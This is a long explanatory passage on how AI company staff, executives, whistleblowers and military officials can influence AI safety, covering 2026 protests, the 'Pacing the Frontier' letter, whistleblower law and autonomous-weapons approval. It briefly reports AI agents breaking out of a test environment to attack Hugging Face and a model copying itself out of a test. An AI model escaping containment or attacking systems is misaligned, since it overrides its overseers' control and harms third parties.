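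OpenAI kept the contract and the general permission for lawful uses. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the additions to the contract were a significant improvement on surveillance but did nothing about autonomous weapons. OpenAI has published only part of the contract, so other clauses could weaken what the additions promise. For that reason, some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole text. Nobody had formally signed the additions when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported them.

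Customers as well as staff put pressure on OpenAI. City AM reports that removals of the ChatGPT app rose by nearly 300 percent on the Saturday after the deal, and that Anthropic's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's download rankings. Outsiders can't tell whether Altman was more worried about employees or customers.

Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against a similar deal when news of it leaked in April. About 1,000 had signed by early May, out of a workforce more than twice as large as in 2018. Google answered with a memo saying it "proudly" works with the military. Nolan's account of the terms suggests that the Google protesters got much less than those at OpenAI.

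| | OpenAI, with the additions | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful uses | Any lawful purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance, but the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to comply |
| Autonomous weapons | The additions don't cover them | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight, again with no enforceable duty |
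| Safety filters | OpenAI controls them, according to Altman | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

### Why some protests worked

At Google in 2018 and at OpenAI in March 2026, staff objected to a single contract that their own executives could change. Both companies could respond without losing much, since Google gave up a small contract and OpenAI kept its contract but tightened the wording. Outsiders were also complaining at the time, and employees who wanted to leave could work elsewhere.

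Google's staff had fewer of these advantages in 2026. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that refusing would put it at a disadvantage. The Pentagon had also just blacklisted Anthropic for refusing. Many Google employees didn't know about the negotiations, or even about the letter. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the deal felt like it was done "in the dark".

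The two victories also differ in how easy they are to undo. Google's managers could delete the weapons pledge at any time because it was only company policy. OpenAI's contract wording is harder to remove because changing it requires the Pentagon's agreement, but the work is classified, so the public can't check whether the Pentagon follows it. Nine months is also too short to judge how long the wording will last. Staff seeking a concession on AI safety would do well to ask for it in a form that managers can't drop quietly, such as the published safety framework that SB 53 obliges the company to follow.

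### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, staff from competing companies jointly appealed to the US government rather than to their employers. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the statement asked the government to support an international effort to create the technical and institutional tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

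The more than 1,200 AI workers who asked for Washington's help were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*).

The signatories were unusually senior. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

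The number of signatories rose quickly, so reports of it differ. A copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. By that evening, the number from OpenAI had reached 350. The list had more than 1,200 names on 29 July and, according to Willison, 1,324 on 2 August.

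By the evening of 28 July, 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind had signed the open letter, according to a rough calculation based on LinkedIn staff numbers and reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By contrast, about nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned.

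Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement on the day it appeared, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The next day, Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI.

The government was less receptive. In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Later that month President Trump signed an accord with the companies, but it was voluntary and covered only American companies, well short of the international effort the signatories had requested.

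Some signatories lost patience. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who signed in July, left in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards AI that improves itself.

### Do staff letters cost the signatories anything?

The letter was arguably not much of a protest, since two companies endorsed it within hours and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The signatories demanded nothing from their employers, and nobody threatened to stop working. Nearly a quarter of the signatories on the 28 July list were anonymous. Calling for government action can also make a company look responsible while it carries on as before.

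Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the text because he thought it played down the danger, for example by opening with the better future AI could create when many experts see a real chance that it destroys civilisation. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the risk is or whether the time to slow down has come. A blunter text, he said, would have attracted fewer and less prominent signatories.

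The letter was useful even if the signatories risked little by signing. Companies that would each slow down if the others did can't act on that willingness until they know the others share it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps to establish "common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. Signatures from chief scientists at rival companies serve that purpose. Legislators can also quote the letter to any signatory whose company later lobbies against the tools requested in it.

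Signing also carried risk, since the customers who sued four AI companies over an alleged slowdown agreement cite the statement as evidence. Some employees went much further than their employers could want. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. His comments are hard to see as publicity, since he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

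Still, the letter is weak evidence of what staff would do if their employer refused to slow down. The Maven letter was a stronger test, because Google's managers plainly did not want to do what the signers asked.

### Executives' proposals to limit AI

Besides signing statements, executives can publish their own proposals. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

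In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going past each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own capabilities improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

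A limit of this kind needs a measurement, and Pachocki (2026) had suggested one, perplexity, eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A tester gives the model a sample of writing and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to each word before seeing it. (Models work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) The model's loss is the average of −ln *p* over the sample, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

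Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could adequately understand and monitor what its AI does. He also published OpenAI's results over time, although he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's results and offering to work on shared measures. But he had doubts about limiting loss. Loss describes a model only after the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and can make it much more capable, so loss misses much of what a finished model can do. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily game the measure, and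 that a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

In under two weeks, senior scientists at two rival companies had released data that companies rarely share and begun to argue about how a limit would work. Few people outside the companies could have started that exchange, because nobody else had the data. The exchange is more specific than anything in the July statement, but publishing a measurement commits a company to much less than accepting a limit does.

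Some critics doubt that executives should lead this effort. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

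Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, suggested comparing what companies publish with what they pay lobbyists to do. Axios reports that he accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals in several states, including Massachusetts, to require outside audits. OpenAI replied that it is developing safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

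Executives can also act on their own warnings without waiting for a law or for rivals to do the same. Altman said OpenAI paused some of its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The pause was temporary and came in response to an accident, but it is better evidence than an essay that he takes the danger seriously. Employees can also cite executives' essays. A safety researcher who wants two more weeks of testing has a stronger case if the chief executive has publicly promised to put caution ahead of speed.

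## Whistleblowing and public resignation

An employee whose manager refuses another two weeks of safety testing can take the concern to someone above the manager or outside the company. A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who reports its wrongdoing or dangers to someone able to act. A public resignation isn't always whistleblowing, because people can explain why they are leaving without revealing anything new.

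### Five places to take a concern

The table describes the position of an employee at an AI company in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

| Route | Audience | Legal cover | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Managers, safety committees, directors | Good for suspected lawbreaking. For dangers that break no law, mainly limited to safety staff | Lost trust or duties, sometimes dismissal |
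| Regulator | State attorney general or a federal agency | Much the same as for an internal report | A long wait, often with no news of the outcome |
| Legislature | Members, their aides and, at a hearing, the public | Patchy, and strongest for testimony about suspected lawbreaking | Loss of anonymity if the testimony is public |
| Journalist | The public, and officials who follow the news | Almost none | Dismissal or a lawsuit if the company identifies the source |
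| Public resignation | The public and former colleagues | Little, and confidentiality duties continue | Salary, unvested shares and access to information |

An employee can use several of these routes, but the order matters because nobody can take back a public statement. An internal report is the quickest way to fix a problem that the company's leaders don't know about. It also creates evidence that the leaders knew about it, which may help a regulator later. But the company learns who objected, unless the employee can report anonymously.

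A regulator can demand documents and go to court, but only over matters the law covers. Legislators can question a company's executives in public, but they can't order it to delay a model. A journalist can publish within days and keep a source's name secret. Someone who resigns publicly can raise concerns without anyone's help, but most resignations get little attention, and the person can no longer see what the company does internally.

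### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best evidence on how employees suffer for whistleblowing comes from cases of corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that companies did not disclose themselves, employees exposed about 17 percent. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, only 7 percent.

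In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said that the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. Many said they had to move to another industry, and often to another town.

Money seems to make people more willing to take that risk. People who expose fraud against the US government can claim a share of what it recovers, and these claims are most common in health care. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health care frauds in the study, compared with 14 percent in industries where such rewards were rare. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

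New York's city council has considered a similar reward for AI whistleblowers. Its speaker, Julie Menin, sponsored a proposal to give them part of any fine that results from their report, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The proposal would not reward someone who reports a danger that no law forbids, since there would be no fine to share.

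AI researchers may suffer less than the employees in the fraud study, because rival companies, nonprofits and governments all want their skills. But they may find it harder to prove their case, since a warning about a future model is partly a forecast, while fraud leaves false accounts that an investigator can check. The study also covers only frauds that came to light, so it leaves out employees whose warnings everyone ignored.

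### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It came a few weeks after news broke about OpenAI's exit agreements, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign one, was among the thirteen. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

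They asked AI companies to make four promises:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- to set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

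The last request is the most contentious. Companies can reasonably object that an employee may misjudge what is safe to publish, since a detailed account of how an AI agent escaped could help somebody else's agent do the same. But without some such protection, a company can ignore every internal report and then punish the person who tells the public.

SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel, which meets part of the second request but doesn't lead to an independent organisation. No American law gives AI staff the protection described in the last request.

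### What SB 53 and the European rules cover

SB 53's whistleblower protections took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true, and must make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

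The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out many people who might have something to report, including contractors, outside advisers and most of the engineers who train models. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

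An older California law partly fills the gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or a manager. An engineer outside the safety team who reports that a large developer has broken its own safety framework probably has protection, because breaking the framework violates SB 53. The same engineer has much less protection when warning about a danger the framework doesn't mention. Neither law protects employees who give confidential documents to a newspaper.

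From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual, anonymised summary of SB 53 reports. This should give the first evidence of how often AI staff use the law.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects more people, covering contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. People can report to the authorities without first telling their employer. They are also protected if they go public after the authorities fail to act, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger.

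The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking the law, which makes the danger easier to report. But member states apply the directive through their own employment laws, so a researcher in San Francisco with an American contract probably can't use it to fight a dismissal.

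### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws are written for people who have seen a crime or a broken rule. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates this problem with the case of the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July. If an employee had noticed beforehand that the test environment was weak and told a government agency, it is unclear whether the employee would have had any protection, because running a test in a weak environment probably broke no law. After the attack, lawyers could argue about which laws OpenAI had broken, but by then a warning would have been too late to prevent it.

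Federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no one broke a rule, but only if they work for the government. New York is the main state that also protects private-sector workers who report such dangers. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, also protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety.

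Congress has considered giving AI staff the same protection. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect private-sector employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, and stop companies from using contracts to force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues think the amendment is stronger because it also covers contractors. As of early December the protections were not law, and Congress was still working on the defence bill.

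Even this standard might not protect a general warning about extinction. In cases brought by government employees, courts have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. A report that a model copied itself out of a test environment describes something specific, but a warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030 may not, even if the employee sincerely believes it.

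Employees who know that their company lied to investors about its safety tests can also report it to the SEC. The agency pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million, and its rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects employees from retaliation only once they report to the SEC itself, so complaining to a manager isn't enough. This route has become more useful as AI companies prepare to go public, because they have to tell investors far more about their risks.

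### Preparing to speak

An employee who is thinking about any of these routes can protect themselves by doing things in this order:

1. **Get independent legal advice.** The company's own lawyers represent the company. Organisations such as Whistleblower Aid and the AI Whistleblower Initiative help people find a lawyer, sometimes for free. The first contact should be from a personal phone or computer, because employers can usually search work devices. Federal law lets people show trade secrets to a lawyer in confidence in order to report a suspected violation of the law.
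2. **Keep a lawful record.** Dated notes of what the employee saw, whom they told and what the answer was are usually safer than copies of confidential files. Taking files can give the company a legitimate reason to fire them. A lawyer can advise on what they may keep.
3. **Check contracts and equity.** The important terms are those on confidentiality, criticism of the company, the dates when shares vest and the company's power to block a sale of shares. Foreign workers should check their visas too. Someone on an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave.
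4. **Choose a recipient.** The best choice is someone who has power over this particular problem and whom the law lets the employee tell. These may be different people, and then the employee has to decide how much risk to accept.
5. **Separate first-hand knowledge from opinion.** A useful statement distinguishes what the employee saw, what colleagues told them and what they expect to happen. One exaggerated claim gives the company an easy way to discredit the rest.

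Legal advice comes first because the other steps depend on it. An employee who collects documents for a month before seeing a lawyer may already have broken a contract.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for about three years on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. In Fortune, Nolan (2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*) wrote that he posted on a Monday, but Forlini (2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*) gave the date as 8 September 2026, a Tuesday. The Associated Press also reported Tuesday.

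Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by 2030, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing anyway because they believed any rival would be less careful. He urged other researchers to consider whether to demand different conditions for their work.

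He did not accuse Anthropic of a specific failure. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected the pressure to race would make it cut corners. Headlines called him a whistleblower, but Ian Krietzberg, a Puck News journalist quoted by Forlini, argued that he wasn't one because everything he had revealed was already public.

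The post reached far more people than any earlier resignation over AI safety. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* reports nearly 76 million views overnight and 115 million by the next day, and Forlini counted more than 150 million on 10 September. The Associated Press reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times.

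Several colleagues then publicly agreed with him while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, said he was correct. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called the account "broadly accurate". These statements probably made Coxon more believable than his post alone did, because Anthropic couldn't dismiss them as the complaints of a recent hire. However, they only confirmed what staff believe, and staff can be wrong about the risk.

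#### Questions about his motives

Coxon denied that his warning was marketing for AI companies, and his finances support his denial. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he would not profit if the company's valuation rose. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly.

Some critics asked whether advocacy groups had organised the announcement. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted. MindStudio's *The Anthropic Whistleblower Post*, an unreliable account that gets his surname wrong, notes that staff of AI safety groups shared the post within minutes and that some of those groups have funding from an early investor in Anthropic. Even that account accepts that none of this shows he was insincere. Someone who wants to be heard has good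 reason to contact a newspaper first, and people who already share a concern are likely to spread a warning quickly.

#### What legislators did next

Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had tried to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress on AI, and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

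Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026). But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sanders had already proposed a superintelligence ban, so the post probably helped to publicise his existing plan. Sanders also arranged the private briefing on 16 September at which Geoffrey Hinton spoke. ContentGrip links that briefing to both the resignation and wider concern about recent security incidents. It also notes that Senator Richard Blumenthal was separately demanding answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack.

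The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) went further, crediting the resignation, without evidence, with bringing Cruz and two other senators together on a bill to require safety testing. The article appeared four days after the post. Senators from two parties rarely agree on a bill that fast, so if they had one, they had probably started work on it before the post. Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown also appeared four days after the post, but he and more than a thousand others had already asked in July for a way to pace AI.

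The clearest result was that Menin asked Coxon to testify to New York's city council on 5 October, at a hearing on several AI bills. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to send representatives after her office warned that it could subpoena them. Unlike a post, a hearing requires the companies to answer in the same room as the former employee. Coxon's name helped him get a place there, but the council was already working on the bills, and the state and federal governments hold the main power over AI.

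#### Why this post spread

Lichtenberg compared the post with earlier departures. Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and drew about a million views in two days. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reports more than 7 million views for Sharma's letter, perhaps because its count is later. By either count, Coxon reached many times more people, although he was less senior than Leike or Sharma.

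Coxon put it down to timing, and most of the evidence supports him. In July the public had learned that AI agents could escape and attack a real company, which made loss of control much easier to imagine. Americans had also turned against data centres that spring. By September, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly wasn't a good thing. Neither had happened when Hinton left Google in 2023.

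Chance probably played a part too. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call it an "availability cascade" when repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it. True and false claims can spread this way equally easily, so Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right or that he had better reasons than Leike or Sharma.

#### Criticism that he was too vague

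Forlini objected that Coxon gave no examples of negligence and proposed no law, so the public and regulators had little to act on. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz said vague warnings would frighten people into supporting "terrible policy". Forlini still saw some value in the post because it made speaking out easier for other researchers, perhaps without having to prove everything themselves.

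It is fair to criticize Coxon for not making a specific request, since he could have asked for a particular law without revealing any secrets. Criticizing him for the missing evidence is less fair, because by his own account he hadn't seen a specific breach at Anthropic. He was also at legal risk, since SB 53 doesn't protect posts on social media and a pre-training researcher is probably not a covered employee under it.

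### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on an agreement among companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

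OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later alleged a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the details.

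The researchers published their own account on 8 October in separate posts and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety bodies.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation |
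| Wang | She had opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She reported opening the email within minutes |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He coordinated the work with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

All three also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, for an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They said the leak had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

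*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that the timing of the dismissals exposes the weakness of voluntary promises. On 12 September, Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. On 29 September, OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which promised outside auditors, and news of the dismissals came two days later. Its authors all either help whistleblowers or have left an AI company themselves, and the timing is consistent with both sides' accounts. A company could support outside testing and still dismiss people for breaking its rules about what to share. It could also use those rules to get rid of people whose openness had become inconvenient.

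Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which happened without seeing the evidence. The company has kept its investigation private, and no court or regulator is known to have ruled on the dispute. The researchers' account is more detailed and so easier to check, but they had good reason to leave out anything that made them look bad. Their letter doesn't describe a danger that OpenAI had hidden from the public, so even by their account they were not whistleblowers in the usual sense.

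This also limits their legal protection. SB 53 probably covers safety researchers like these, but it does not protect disclosures to an independent evaluator such as METR. A safety employee can therefore share information with an evaluator at the company's request, lose their job over how they shared it, and have no clear claim under the law. Congress or California could fix this by protecting what staff tell an auditor their company has hired. The gap will matter more once the companies that signed the accord hire auditors, which they promised to do by the end of December.

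The dismissals can affect remaining staff even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal one month can end a career the next, everyone has to guess what is allowed. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would be useful whoever is right about the dismissals. They also asked the company to keep its promises to outside auditors and to stop making models harder to monitor.

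An earlier case shows how difficult retaliation is to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the firing. An employer can nearly always point to another reason, so the rule about who must prove what often decides these cases.

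### What makes a resignation effective

There have been too few public resignations over AI safety to measure what works, and each happened in a different political climate. Comparing them still offers some guidance to someone deciding whether to leave publicly.

A warning is harder to dismiss when the person making it has given something up. Coxon gave up unvested shares and Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which made it difficult to claim that either was motivated by money. Such sacrifices reduce doubts about a person's sincerity, but they don't show that the warning is correct.

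Agreement from colleagues who stay is probably worth more than another departure. Coxon's colleagues could confirm what he said about beliefs inside the company and could still argue for changes there. Someone planning to resign could ask trusted colleagues beforehand whether they would publicly confirm the main claims, though this would put the colleagues' jobs at risk.

Specific evidence gives other people something to act on. Kokotajlo confirmed a written policy, and OpenAI abolished most of it within days. Coxon described a race among companies that neither of his former employers could end alone. His resignation drew far more attention, but Kokotajlo's disclosure produced a clearer change. A person who can't point to a document or an incident can at least ask for a measure that is already drafted, such as the federal whistleblower bill.

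Someone who plans to resign publicly can wait until the public is more likely to listen. If they leave during a hearing or soon after an incident, lawmakers and reporters can use their testimony immediately. But waiting means continuing to do work they think is dangerous, and the chance may never come.

Each public resignation could make later ones less effective. Reporters may treat the tenth one as old news, and Forlini began her article on Coxon with "Another day, another doomsday AI post". If people who warn of a catastrophe by 2030 are wrong about the date, the next warning will be less believable. Each departure also leaves fewer concerned insiders to confirm what the next person to leave says.

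So far, though, repetition hasn't reduced the audience, since the resignation with by far the most views came after years of similar ones. Earlier departures may have helped, because several people saying the same thing are harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee. The more likely problem is that each new resignation adds less information. Officials who have heard five researchers say that their colleagues fear extinction learn little from a sixth, but they would learn a lot from a researcher with evidence that the company had skipped a safety test.

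## The military: influence within the chain of command

Some people in uniform, and the civilians who work with them, have formal authority over which AI weapons the armed forces buy and how they use them. But a soldier who thinks a weapon is unsafe can't post a warning and quit the same week, as an AI researcher can. Officers need permission to resign, enlisted troops serve out a contract, and either can be court-martialed for disobeying a lawful order.

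### Positions that shape military AI

Commanders decide whether to use a weapon on a mission, and they can insist on more human control than the rules require. Those who command a whole region have usually served for more than thirty years. Doctrine writers, who write the manuals that units train from, are often much more junior. A major who adds a step requiring an operator to confirm each target can change how thousands of people use a weapon.

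Testers find out whether a weapon works against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Procurement officials choose suppliers and negotiate contracts, including any limits on use. In summer 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a new post to oversee unmanned systems for attack and defence, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026).

Military lawyers judge whether a new weapon is lawful. Civilian policy staff write the department's rules and run the reviews those rules require. For example, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, was responsible for updating the policy on autonomous weapons, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Contractors' engineers decide what an operator sees on screen and how easily the operator can call off an attack.

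Becoming a colonel usually takes more than twenty years, so joining as a civilian or working for a contractor is a quicker way in. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump ordered agencies to use special hiring and pay rules for AI specialists and to start setting up a reserve of outside experts.

### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

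The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) first issued in 2012. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone sent after one particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last few kilometres. A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds is autonomous, and senior officials must normally approve it twice.

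Trump's June memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, which meant by 3 September. The Department of War's *DoW Directives*, the official list, still had the January 2023 version in mid-August. Under that version, a new autonomous weapon goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What one person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A military service describes the weapon it wants | A staff officer can propose a time limit, a boundary or a step for human confirmation |
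| Classification | Officials decide whether the weapon needs senior review, and record the reason if it doesn't | An official can question an exemption or ask for advice from a working group |
| First legal review | Lawyers check the design against domestic and international law | A lawyer can object, or advise limits on how troops may use the weapon |
| Approval for development | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must all approve | Any of the three can refuse |
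| Testing | Testers try the weapon in realistic conditions, including against countermeasures | The director of operational testing can withhold approval of the test plan for weapons the office oversees |
| Approval for fielding | After a further legal review, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman, must all approve | Any of the three can refuse |
| Use | Commanders use the weapon within the approved limits | A commander can demand more human control or leave the weapon unused |

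Many people can delay a weapon, though few can stop it. According to DefenseScoop (2023), members of the working group represent the department's policy, legal, testing, research, procurement and AI offices, as well as the Joint Staff. They advise the senior officials, so one member who raises a good question can delay an approval until somebody answers it.

A weapon's classification determines whether the senior officials see it at all. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that an operator selected. A policy official who settled that question in the next version could affect every later weapon of this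 type.

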